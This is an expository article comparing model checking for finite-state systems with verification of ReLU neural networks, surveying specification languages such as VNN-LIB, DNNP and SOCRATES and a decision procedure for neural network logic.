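# Specification languages for neural networks and the search for one algorithm that checks any property

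## Model checking, neural networks and the question of a general verifier

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its designers require. It needs a mathematical description of the system and a specification, which is a requirement written in a language precise enough for a machine to process. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input or every possible run. For systems with finitely many states, which include many communication protocols, a program called a model checker can do the proving without human help. It takes a system and any formula of a fixed logic, and returns either "holds" or a counterexample, typically a run that breaks the requirement.

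Neural networks are now used in systems that engineers would like to verify in the same sense, such as self-driving cars and collision avoidance for aircraft. A neural network is also a kind of program, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with numbers that a training procedure chose. Protocols have one specification language and one algorithm that decides every property in it. Whether neural networks can have the same depends on which features of model checking still apply to functions on the real numbers instead of finite graphs.

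### Two logics for systems that run forever

A model checker represents a system as a graph. The nodes are the system's states, each of which fixes the value of every variable, and the arrows are the steps the system can take. Every state has at least one outgoing arrow, so runs never end; a program that stops repeats its last state. Each state also has a list of the basic facts that are true in it, such as "request" or "grant".

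Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Besides "and", "or" and "not" it has the operators X (at the next step), F (now or at some later step), G (at every step from now on) and U (until). The requirement that every request is eventually answered becomes

G(request → F grant)

and a system satisfies the formula when all its runs do. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, uses a stricter version, G(request → (request U grant)), under which the request must also stay up until the grant arrives.

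Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures that opens from each state. Every temporal operator in it follows a quantifier over paths, either A ("on every path") or E ("on some path"). The requirement that from every state a reset can be reached becomes

AG EF reset

This requires only that a reset remain possible from every state the system enters, so the system may run forever without resetting.

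No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF reset, as a two-state machine shows. The machine can loop in its working state forever, or step from there to reset and back, so AG EF reset holds. Deleting the arrow to reset makes AG EF reset fail. But the one remaining run was already a run of the old machine, so every LTL formula true of the old machine is also true of the new one. CTL has gaps too, since it cannot express that something eventually happens on every fair run, where a fair run might be one in which each process gets its turn infinitely often. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla noted this in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), and changed the meaning of the path quantifiers so that they range over fair runs only.

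### Checking a CTL formula

People used to prove concurrent programs correct by hand from axioms and inference rules, which was tedious and took ingenuity. Clarke and colleagues replaced the proof with an algorithm that labels the program's state graph. It goes through the specification's subformulas from shortest to longest and marks each state with the ones that are true there. When it reaches a compound formula, the states are already labelled correctly for its parts, so it only has to evaluate the outermost operator.

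One example is checking AG EF reset on a machine with four states. Idle leads to busy or reset, busy leads to idle or failed, reset leads to idle, and failed leads only to itself. The checker first marks the one state where "reset" is true. To evaluate EF reset, it follows the arrows backwards from that state and marks idle, then busy, but not failed. AG EF reset is true in a state if no path from it leads to an unmarked state, so the checker next follows the arrows backwards from failed and reaches busy, idle and reset. The formula is therefore false in all four states, and the path from idle through busy to failed is the evidence. Adding an arrow from failed to reset would make the formula true in every state.

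Going backwards suits the quantifier E. For "on every path, eventually", the algorithm searches forwards, and a cycle on which the awaited event never happens settles the answer as no. Either way, one pass over the graph takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of arrows. A formula has as many subformulas as it has operators and operands, which gives the total cost:

time proportional to (length of formula) × (states + arrows)

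Clarke and colleagues tried the method on the Alternating Bit Protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable line. Its graph had 251 states. The checker at first rejected the specification because the line might lose the same message at every attempt. As is typical of the method, the counterexample exposed an assumption that nobody had written down. The checker accepted the specification once they restricted the check to fair runs, which exclude such endless loss.

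### Checking an LTL formula

An LTL formula describes a whole infinite run, so labels on single states are no longer enough to check it. The usual algorithm uses Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph with a start state, some accepting states, and arrows labeled with symbols. It accepts an infinite sequence of symbols if some matching path through the graph visits an accepting state infinitely often. The example in Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, has two states and accepts exactly the sequences of 0s and 1s in which 1 appears infinitely often.

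To check a formula, the algorithm first negates it and builds an automaton that accepts the runs violating the original formula. For G(request → F grant), these are the runs in which a request occurs at some point and no grant ever follows. Two states are enough for this automaton. It can stay in the first state on any input. At a step with a request and no grant, it can move to the second, accepting state, where it can remain only as long as no grant occurs.

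Next the algorithm combines this automaton with the system into a product graph, whose nodes are pairs of a system state and an automaton state. An infinite path through the product that keeps visiting accepting pairs is a run of the system that breaks the requirement. Since the product is finite, such a path exists exactly when some accepting pair can be reached from the start and also from itself. Graph search can check this in time linear in the size of the product. If the search finds such a pair, the path to it followed by the cycle is a counterexample, such as a request followed by a loop in which the server keeps serving someone else. If the search finds none, the property holds.

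The automaton for a formula can have exponentially many states in the formula's length. Negating the formula before translating it avoids the second exponential that complementing the automaton would add. Vardi gives a running time of O(|P| · 2^O(|φ|)) for a system P and a formula φ, which is linear in the system and exponential in the formula. Vardi considers that reasonable because specifications are usually short, but Clarke and colleagues ruled out linear-time logic for their tool because of the exponential dependence on the formula.

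### The size of the system, and what makes the method uniform

"Linear in the system" here means linear in the size of the state graph, which can be far larger than the program text. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) describe the "state explosion problem", in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, gives the example of ten processes that run side by side with ten states each, which together have ten billion combined states. Doubling the states of each process raises the total to about ten trillion, and doubling the number of processes instead raises it to 10^20. In 1986 the practical limit was a few thousand states, and much of the field's later research went into raising it.

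Model checking may take a lot of computation, but a new property does not require a new method. The existing algorithm can take it as input for three reasons. First, the specification language has a fixed, exact syntax and meaning, so the algorithm's designers know in advance what it must handle. Second, the algorithm follows the structure of the formula. CTL labelling treats one subformula at a time, and Vardi's construction for LTL uses the subformulas and their negations as the states of a first, intermediate automaton. Third, the system is finite, so every search ends.

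### ReLU networks

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of real numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds constants, and passes each result through an activation function. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls this unit "on" when it passes its input through and "off" when it outputs zero. A ReLU network contains only these units and linear maps.

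Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three ReLU units that computes the larger of its inputs:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The last two terms together equal x2, since one of them is zero and the other equals x2. The first term adds x1 − x2 if x1 is larger than x2, and zero otherwise. On the input (3, 5) the three units output 0, 5 and 0, and the network returns 5. On (−4, −1) they output 0, 0 and 1, and the network returns −1.

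Bollig gives a second network with the same shape but with weights like 0.33 and 1.13, which are closer to what training produces. Its output is close to the maximum on three pairs of positive numbers, with 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). On (−5, −3), however, all three units output 0 and the network returns its constant term, 0.07, where the maximum is −3. Tests on positive numbers alone would miss this error and suggest that the network approximates the maximum. A verifier checking whether the output stays within 0.5 of the maximum for all inputs between −10 and 10 would have to return a counterexample such as (−5, −3).

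Model checking does not apply directly, because there are infinitely many inputs and no finite graph to search. There is a different kind of finiteness, though. The activation pattern of an input is the record of which ReLU units are on and which are off for it. Within one pattern every unit either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear there. For the exact maximum network, leaving aside the lines x1 = x2 and x2 = 0, there are four patterns:

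| Inputs | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2) | ReLU(−x2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2, x2 > 0 | on | on | off | (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1 |
| x1 > x2, x2 < 0 | on | off | on | (x1 − x2) − (−x2) = x1 |
| x1 < x2, x2 > 0 | off | on | off | x2 |
| x1 < x2, x2 < 0 | off | off | on | −(−x2) = x2 |

We can prove that the output is never smaller than x1 by checking each row of the table. In the first two rows the output equals x1. In the other two it equals x2, which is larger than x1 there, and on the dividing lines the neighbouring formulas agree. These four cases cover infinitely many inputs, but larger networks can require far more cases, because a network with n units has up to 2^n patterns. For 300 units, that upper limit has 91 digits. The patterns may not all occur (the three units here allow eight, but the table has only four), but it takes work to find out which ones do.

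### Sound and complete verifiers

Many verifiers avoid the case split by estimating the range of possible outputs. Suppose the inputs of the maximum network lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. A simple method computes bounds for each unit separately. The first and second units each output something between 0 and 1, and the third always outputs 0, so the method bounds the network's output between 0 and 2. It does not account for the fact that the first two units cannot both output 1, because the first needs x2 = 0 for that and the second needs x2 = 1. The method can therefore confirm that the output stays below 3, but it cannot confirm the true bound of 1.

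A verifier like this is sound, meaning that it never reports that a false property holds, but incomplete, meaning that it doesn't always reach an answer. Albarghouthi uses this distinction to divide the field into complete verification, which turns the network into a system of constraints and solves it, and approximate verification, which pushes whole sets of inputs through the network at once, as the interval calculation does. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) classifies methods more finely by what they guarantee. Besides a plain yes or a counterexample, a method may guarantee a bound on one side, bounds on both sides that tighten the longer it runs, or only a statistical margin of error.

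Model checkers for LTL and CTL are decision procedures. They are sound and complete for every formula of their logic, so they always stop with the right answer. A general verifier for neural networks would have to meet the same standard, and a method that is complete for only one type of property does not meet it.

### How hard a problem can be

Even where a decision procedure exists, it may be too slow to use. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the time or memory they need as the input grows, and a few of these classes recur in the study of network verification.

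- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as a satisfying assignment for a Boolean formula.
- co-NP is the mirror image, in which every "no" has such a certificate, for example a counterexample to a claim about all inputs.
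- The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder above NP and co-NP, with one more level for each further switch between "there exists" and "for all" in the question.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes; checking LTL formulas is among the hardest of them.
- ∃R, read "exists R", contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to whether a polynomial equation has a solution in the real numbers.
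- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input and always stops.

The class ∃R is the least familiar of these. *The Nesting Bird Box Problem is ER-complete* (2026) gives its simplest definition, which is based on the problem of deciding whether a polynomial p with integer coefficients and any number of variables has real numbers x with p(x) = 0. Inequalities can also be written as equations. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) expresses x < y as (y − x)z² − 1 = 0, which has a real solution z exactly when y is larger than x. Problems in NP have short certificates, but no one has found any for the hardest problems in ∃R. Writing out a solution's digits doesn't always work, because some solutions, such as those of x² = 2, have infinitely many.

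∃R contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. Schaefer and colleagues could not rule out that NP and ∃R are equal, though they report that most people think this unlikely. For networks, the distinction matters whenever a property multiplies unknown quantities together, because problems with only linear constraints stay within the more familiar classes.

### The question as a survey put it in 2018

The survey by Huang and colleagues covered 202 papers, most of them from after 2017. It included properties such as local robustness (small changes to an input don't change its label), output reachability (which outputs a set of inputs can produce) and the Lipschitzian property (a limit on how fast the output changes with the input). Among the challenges they listed at the end was that each property had its own notation and its own set of ad hoc techniques.

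Protocol verification was once in a similar position. Earlier tools searched a protocol's states for deadlocks or messages that no process expected. Clarke and colleagues wrote that the obvious advantage of temporal logic was that it gave "a uniform notation for expressing a wide variety of correctness properties". Huang and colleagues drew the parallel explicitly. They wrote that LTL and CTL can express many properties of concurrent systems, and that research should develop a high-level language for the correctness of neural networks, which would enable general analysis techniques in place of ad hoc ones.

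They also identified an obstacle that does not arise with protocols. A network learns its task from examples, and often those examples are the only specification of the task. They tentatively suggested extracting specifications from the training data, for instance from how the samples are distributed in the input space.

A common specification language does not guarantee a general verification technique, even though model checking has both. Arithmetic on the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and quantifiers, is a clear language, but no algorithm can decide which of its sentences are true. LTL and CTL have decision procedures because the systems they describe are finite. Candidate languages for neural networks have since appeared, including the neural network logic in Bollig's lecture notes, and a language for networks that control a machine over time also needs temporal operators.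 It remains open how much such a language can express and still have a decision procedure, particularly one that is practical to run.

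## What specification languages for neural networks can say

In network verification, a language is general if it can express many kinds of property, an algorithm is general if it can decide every formula of its language, and a file format is general if many tools can read it. Model checking has a language and an algorithm that decides every formula in it, but for neural networks, progress on the language, the algorithm or the file format may not improve the other two.

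*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) measured how far file formats alone can limit verifiers. Of the 223 pairings that seemed possible between 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks, only 68 worked without conversion. The paper's toolbox translates networks and properties between formats and simplifies them, which raised the number to 166 without changing the verification algorithms.

### Nine test properties

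The nine properties below differ enough to show what a specification language can and cannot express. In the formulas, N(x) is the output of network N on input x, class(N(x)) is the label with the highest score, and ‖x − c‖ is the largest difference between matching entries of x and c.

Local robustness requires that small changes to one particular input leave its label alone. If c is a photograph that the network labels "dog", every image within a distance ε of c must get the same label:

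∀x (‖x − c‖ ≤ ε → class(N(x)) = class(N(c)))

The input c is fixed, so a user can compute class(N(c)) beforehand, and the formula then concerns only one unknown run of the network.

Monotonicity requires that a larger input never gives a smaller output. A network that estimates house prices should not lower its estimate when only the floor area, x₁, increases:

∀x, x′ (x₁ ≤ x′₁ and x, x′ agree in all other entries → N(x) ≤ N(x′))

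Equivalence requires that two networks give nearly the same output on every input. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, use the example of a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher":

∀x |student(x) − teacher(x)| ≤ ε

Monotonicity and equivalence are relational properties, or hyperproperties. They compare several runs, either of one network or of two, so a single run cannot violate them. For example, a network that estimates house prices violates monotonicity if it gives a larger house a lower estimate than a smaller but otherwise identical one.

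Surjectivity requires that the network can produce every output in some range. For a steering network with commands between −1 and 1, this is

∀y (−1 ≤ y ≤ 1 → ∃x N(x) = y)

Here "there exists" follows "for all", which is a quantifier alternation. A single run cannot refute this formula, because refuting it requires finding a command y and proving that no input produces it.

Absence of a backdoor trigger has the same pattern. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a network, and the trigger is what sets it off, for instance a sticker in the corner of an image that turns every label into "speed limit". Let x ⊕ t be the image x with the pattern t pasted over that corner. The label ℓ has no trigger if every pattern fails on at least one image:

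∀t ∃x class(N(x ⊕ t)) ≠ ℓ

If x ranges only over a fixed list of 100 photographs, "there exists x" becomes an "or" with 100 parts, and the alternation disappears.

Safety under faults in the weights requires that the network still behaves when a hardware fault has changed its stored numbers slightly. If w are the intended weights and N_v is the same network with weights v, the property is

∀v ∀x (‖v − w‖ ≤ δ and x is an allowed input → N_v(x) is a safe output)

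There is no alternation, but the network now multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, so the constraints are no longer linear.

A controller can also have requirements over time. A heating system may let a room get warmer than 25 degrees, as long as the temperature always returns below that threshold. In LTL this is

G F (temperature < 25)

Each temperature depends on the previous one and the network's last command, so the specification must describe the room as well as the network.

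A lender may require that approval rates differ by at most 5 percentage points between two groups of applicants:

|P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)| ≤ 0.05

Whether this is true depends on who applies, so the specification must include a probability distribution over applicants.

The last property is that a car's network always brakes at stop signs:

∀x (x shows a stop sign → N(x) = brake)

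This looks like a formula but isn't one, because nobody can write "x shows a stop sign" as a condition on pixel values. That is partly why people train networks to recognise the signs.

### VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB is the most common format for network properties. Verifiers read it in VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. A VNN-LIB file contains only the property, and the network is in a separate file in the ONNX exchange format. VNN-LIB's notation comes from SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints.

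In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the variables X_0, X_1 and so on stand for the network's inputs and Y_0, Y_1 and so on for its outputs. The file lists the conditions that a counterexample to the property must meet. To check robustness around an image of the digit 7, it gives a lower and an upper bound for every pixel and requires some other digit's score to be at least as high as the score for 7. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the property holds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

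*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the earlier version of the language. One is that it has no formal syntax, so each developer wrote their own parser, and some tools accept files that others reject.

The format can also express only queries about one run of one network, with a single input and a single output. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) links this limit to the format's origin in work on local robustness. Monotonicity compares two runs, so to check it, users merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The verifier has no information that the halves are copies, so it cannot reuse results from one for the other. The merged file also differs from the file that runs in the product.

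The remaining faults are the lack of types and of a semantics. Without types, a query cannot specify whether its numbers are exact reals or rounded floating-point numbers. Many verifiers reason about reals, but the deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how such discrepancies affected scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by no more than a small tolerance. The judges could therefore have counted both answers as correct when one tool proved a property and another submitted a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version of it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that depends on the tolerance can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

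Without a semantics, a query has no defined mathematical meaning, so nobody can prove that a verifier answers it correctly. ONNX also lacks a semantics. Its documentation defines convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A query now starts with its version number, then declares one or more networks, and then constrains their inputs and outputs. This one (without the version line) checks monotonicity for a network that estimates the price of a house from its floor area and age:

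```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output P real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output Q real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] B[0]))
(assert (== A[1] B[1]))
(assert (> P[0] Q[0]))
```

The line with "equal-to" declares g to be the same model as f, so the query describes two runs of one network, on houses A and B. The assertions require that A is no larger than B, both are the same age, and A gets the higher estimate. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that the network is monotone in floor area. Any solution is a pair of houses that breaks the property.

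If g were a retrained version of f, the query would use "isomorphic-to", which is for models with the same structure but different weights. Either declaration allows the verifier to share its deductions between the networks. A query can also declare a hidden layer and constrain its values, which version 1.0 did not allow. The user supplies the ONNX files when starting the verifier rather than naming them in the declarations, so the same query can be reused after retraining.

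Every input and output has a numeric type, and comparing values of different types is an error. The type "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues included it because many existing verifiers work that way, although the result may be wrong for the network that actually runs.

Defining what a query means was harder, because that depends on what the ONNX file means, and ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. The standard therefore defines queries using only a "network theory", a list of everything a model format must supply: its number types, the function each model computes, the meaning of operations such as + and ≤, and a test for whether two models have the same structure. If ONNX adds a number type, the list for ONNX changes but VNN-LIB does not. The same definitions would also work for the file format of PyTorch,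 a common training library. But a working group formed in 2024 to write a formal semantics for part of ONNX had announced no release date by 2026. Until that semantics exists, the exact meaning of a query about an ONNX file still depends partly on informal documentation.

They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which checks definitions and proofs that people write. This rules out contradictions between the grammar, the types and the semantics. Developers can use the Agda version to prove that their verifier follows the standard, though it does not itself verify any verifier.

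The assertions remain quantifier-free. A query always asks

∃X (all assertions are true of X and of the networks' outputs on X)

where X contains the inputs of all declared networks. A property that begins with "for all" and has no other quantifiers fits once the user has negated it, as in the house price example. Surjectivity doesn't fit, because its negation is "there exists a y such that for all x, N(x) ≠ y", and a query has no place for the inner "for all".

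Using several copies of a network can make up for some of this. To look for a backdoor trigger on 100 photographs, a user can declare 100 copies, require the same pattern in the corner of every input, and require the label ℓ from each copy. A solution is a trigger that works on all 100. For the heating system, three copies in a chain can represent three time steps, if simple arithmetic describes how the room warms and cools. The user can then search for a starting temperature from which the room stays at 25 degrees or more for all three steps. If there is none, the temperature always returns below 25 degrees within three steps. A room that sometimes needs four steps would fail this check but might still satisfy the LTL formula.

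There may also be no tool that accepts a given valid query. For example, the grammar allows multiplying two unknowns, which many verifiers cannot handle. The standard therefore defines named subsets of the language, and a verifier can report which features it supports, such as queries about a single network only. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these and used the 1.0 version when they encountered a construct they did not support. The organisers aim to use only 2.0 in the next competition.

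### DNNP and SOCRATES

Two older languages let users write "for all" directly instead of describing a counterexample. DNNP is the property language of the DNNV toolbox, and its formulas are Python code. The core of a local robustness property is

Forall(x_, Implies(And(…), argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x))))

where the "And" contains the bounds on x_ and argmax returns the label with the highest score. Since this is Python, the same file can load the dataset, pick an image and normalise it exactly as the training code did. Cordeiro and colleagues describe DNNP as lacking quantifiers, which is too strong, because Forall is one. The published part of the grammar does, however, have no "there exists".

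Shriver and colleagues designed DNNP to express whatever existing verifiers could check, so the language was limited to what the tools of 2021 could handle. Their toolbox, DNNV, can rewrite one kind of property as another. In one of their examples, a network that classifies pictures of clothes must not score "pullover" below "sneaker" when it labels an image "coat". Some verifiers accept only robustness properties. For these, DNNV adds layers to the end of the network that classify each output as a violation or not, and the verifier then checks that the extended network never classifies an output as a violation.

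SOCRATES, by Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, has an assertion language in which every property has the form

∀x̄ (precondition → postcondition)

The variables x̄ all stand for network inputs, and the conditions compare outputs, labels, single entries and distances. With two variables, the language can express relational properties such as global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs get the same label, and a form of individual fairness, which requires the same label for any two people who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender.

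One of the platform's analysis methods works for every formula of this language. It looks for a counterexample by turning the negated property into a number that is zero exactly when the property is violated. A condition such as a ≤ b contributes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A standard optimiser then tries to reduce the number to zero. Like CTL labelling, this translation follows the structure of the formula, so a new property needs no new method. But the optimiser can miss a counterexample, so a failed search does not prove that the property holds. SOCRATES therefore has no decision procedure for its language.

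In one experiment, the method took less than a second to show that an income classifier was unfair, because changing one person's age value from 4 to 2.8769 changed the predicted label. A second method tests random inputs to decide, with a chosen error rate, whether the property holds with at least a given probability. Daggitt and colleagues count this as support for probabilistic properties, such as "at most 10% of inputs violate a condition". But the probability is a setting of the method and cannot appear inside a formula.

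Pham and colleagues collected 12,347 verification tasks, and their format could express every task they had encountered. However, 10,000 of the collected tasks check the local robustness of a single image classifier, so the collection is a weak test of how much the format can express.

### The "programming language challenge"

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on verification algorithms and neglected the languages used with them. They write "properties" rather than "specifications" because the second term would imply "a sufficiently general specification language", which they think does not exist yet. Several of their complaints were about VNN-LIB 1.0. Version 2.0 has since addressed its missing syntax and semantics and its restriction to one network, but two other complaints still apply.

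A specification language needs a way to refer to a dataset, which VNN-LIB queries lack. A specification should cover only the inputs that a network will receive in use. A digit classifier's output on random noise, for example, doesn't matter. No one can define that set of inputs exactly, so specifications usually cover a small region around each training example instead. Training sets can contain hundreds of millions of examples, so writing out all the regions is impractical.

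The other complaint is about what they call the embedding gap. Engineers specify systems in terms of speeds, distances and switches, but a network receives only a list of numbers. Suppose a yes-or-no input is coded as 1.0 or 0.0. The exact constraint "x = 0 or x = 1" adds a case split for every such input, which makes verification much slower, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A verifier may then return a counterexample with x = 0.97, which matches no possible input. The income classifier may be an example. All the other values for that person are whole numbers, and the original age value was 4, so 2.8769 probably doesn't correspond to a real applicant.

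Their ideal is a single language for the training code, the network and its specification, with types precise enough to state the specification. They consider this hard to achieve and propose a nearer goal, an expressive language whose compiler passes each part of the work to an existing tool. CAISAR and Vehicle are prototypes of such languages. NeSAL, a proposal for properties that depend on what an input means, had not been implemented. They treat controllers that act over time and probabilistic properties as separate research directions.

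A specification language alone would meet only half of what Huang and colleagues asked for, because they also wanted general analysis techniques. The ideal language should be able to state, for example, that a training process converges. No algorithm can decide all statements of that kind, so someone has to supply a proof for the computer to check.

### Which language can express which property

In the table, "yes" means that a user can write the property about the network file without changing it. VNN-LIB 2.0 would allow a query about weight faults if an engineer exported a model that takes its own weights as inputs, but the file verified would then differ from the one that runs, as it does when two copies are merged. DNNP's entry for equivalence is "unclear" because its syntax allows several named networks, but Daggitt and colleagues list it as not supporting properties of more than one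 network.

| Property | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | DNNP | SOCRATES | Reason for the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Monotonicity | no | yes | yes | yes | A 1.0 query describes only one run |
| Equivalence of two networks | no | yes | unclear | no | 1.0 and SOCRATES allow one network per property |
| Surjectivity | no | no | no | no | Needs "there exists" after "for all" |
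| No backdoor trigger | no | for a fixed list of images | for a fixed list of images | for a fixed list of images | Same alternation when all images count; 1.0 also lacks multiple runs |
| Safety under weight faults | no | no | no | no | The weights are constants in the model, not variables |
| Always returns below a threshold | no | for a fixed number of steps | at best for a fixed number of steps | at best for a fixed number of steps | No temporal operators |
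| Approval rates within 5 points | no | no | no | no | No probabilities in formulas; SOCRATES can test one failure rate but not compare two |
| Stops at stop signs | no | no | no | no | No formula for "stop sign" |

Expressing surjectivity and the full backdoor property requires only linear constraints and more quantifiers. Bollig's neural network logic, which extends linear real arithmetic, has these quantifiers.

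## A decision procedure for every linear first-order property of a ReLU network

Neural network logic (NNL) allows quantifiers in any order, and an algorithm can decide every NNL sentence for ReLU networks. This algorithm is the closest counterpart neural networks have to a model checker for LTL.

### Linear real arithmetic and NNL

NNL extends linear real arithmetic, a logic whose variables range over the real numbers. Bollig defines linear real arithmetic with two rules:

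terms: t ::= a·x | b | t + t

formulas: φ ::= t ≤ t | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ∃x φ

Here a and b are rational constants, x is any variable, and the vertical bars separate the alternatives. A term is therefore a constant, a constant times a variable, or a sum of terms. Everything else is an abbreviation. For instance, s = t abbreviates "s ≤ t and t ≤ s", and ∀x φ abbreviates ¬∃x ¬φ. A formula is a sentence if quantifiers bind all its variables, and a sentence is either true or false. One true sentence is

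∀x ∀y (x < y → ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y))

which means that between any two different real numbers there is a third. The grammar has no way to multiply two variables.

NNL adds one more kind of formula,

N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ)

which is true when the network N outputs y₁, …, yₙ on the input x₁, …, xₘ. N is a particular network with all its weights, and a formula can contain several networks. If x stands for the whole list of inputs, a student network S agrees with its teacher T to within ε when

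∀x, y, z (S(x) = y ∧ T(x) = z → y − z ≤ ε ∧ z − y ≤ ε)

A network is injective if different inputs never give the same output:

∀x, x′, y (N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y → x = x′)

Surjectivity is shorter, but it contains an alternation:

∀y ∃x N(x) = y

The absence of a backdoor trigger for the label ℓ has the same pattern. Leaving out the bounds on pixel values, it is

∀t ∃x, y (N(x ⊕ t) = y ∧ (y₁ > y_ℓ ∨ … ∨ yₙ > y_ℓ))

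Pasting the pattern t over the corner of x only replaces some variables with others, so it needs no arithmetic. Of the nine test properties, NNL can express these two as well as local robustness, monotonicity and equivalence. It can also express the heating requirement for a fixed number of steps. It can't express the remaining three because they involve products of unknowns, probabilities or a definition of "stop sign".

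### Removing the network from the formula

The decision procedure starts by replacing each network with ordinary arithmetic. If a unit computes h = ReLU(z), its formula has two cases:

(z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ h = z)

Writing R(z, h) for this formula, the network for the maximum of two numbers becomes

∃h₁, h₂, h₃ (R(x₁ − x₂, h₁) ∧ R(x₂, h₂) ∧ R(−x₂, h₃) ∧ y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃)

The translation works the same way for deeper networks, with one new variable for each unit. A network with 300 units gives 300 two-case conditions, whose cases can combine in up to 2^300 ways. The formula's length stays polynomial in the size of the network because the translation doesn't write out these combinations, but the method that decides the formula still has to deal with the combinations.

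The new variables need quantifiers of their own, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that these add no alternations. The input determines the value of every unit, so exactly one list of unit values matches it. "There are matching unit values for which φ holds" therefore means the same as "φ holds for all matching unit values". The new variables can join whichever block of quantifiers is already there, so surjectivity still has only one alternation. This matters because the amount of computation needed for a decision depends heavily on the number of alternations.

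The resulting formula no longer contains a network, so any decision procedure for linear real arithmetic will work. Tarski proved long ago that real arithmetic is decidable even with multiplication, so such procedures exist. Two kinds are useful here, one that turns the formula into an automaton and one that removes its variables one at a time.

### Deciding a formula with automata

Bollig's proof uses Büchi automata, as LTL model checking does. It writes each real number as an infinite word containing a sign, binary digits, a point and infinitely many further digits. The number 6.5, for example, is +110.1000… . Several numbers together form one word with several rows, aligned at the point, and the automaton reads one column at a time. The sum 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 looks like this:

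```
x:  +  0  1  .  1  0  0  …
y:  +  0  0  .  1  0  0  …
s:  +  1  0  .  0  0  0  …
```

An automaton can check such a sum from left to right if its state records whether a carry still has to arrive from the right. In the first column, 0 + 0 gives 1 only if a carry arrives. In the next column, 1 + 0 gives 0 and produces that carry only if it receives a carry itself. The column after the point supplies it, because 1 + 1 gives 0 and produces a carry. All later digits are zero, and no carry is due. The automaton rejects the word if a column doesn't fit the state, for instance if the digits are 1, 1 and 0 when no carry is due.

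Comparison works similarly, and multiplication by a constant reduces to addition. 2x is x + x, 5x is 4x + x, and y = ¾x is equivalent to 4y = 3x.

A number can have several encodings. The word +110.0111… also encodes 6.5, zero can have either sign, and any number can have extra leading zeros. The simple addition automaton therefore misses some correct sums. For example, it accepts 0.111… + 0.111… = 1.111… but rejects the same sum with the result written as 10.000… . Bollig fixes this by combining the addition automaton with one that recognises when two rows encode the same number.

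The rest of the construction follows the structure of the formula:

| In the formula | Operation on automata |
|---|---|
| t₁ ≤ t₂ | an automaton that compares two rows |
| φ ∨ ψ | union: accept what either automaton accepts |
| ¬φ | complement: accept the well-formed words that the automaton rejects |
| ∃x φ | projection: delete the row for x from every column |

After the row for x is deleted, the automaton accepts a word exactly when some number could have filled that row. That number may have needed more digits than the others, so a further step adds the encodings with fewer leading zeros. "For all" needs no separate operation because it is equivalent to "not, there exists, not".

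For a sentence, the construction eventually deletes every row. The last step is to check whether the automaton accepts at least one word, using the same graph search as in LTL model checking. Each position in the word is a binary digit here, rather than a step in time as in LTL.

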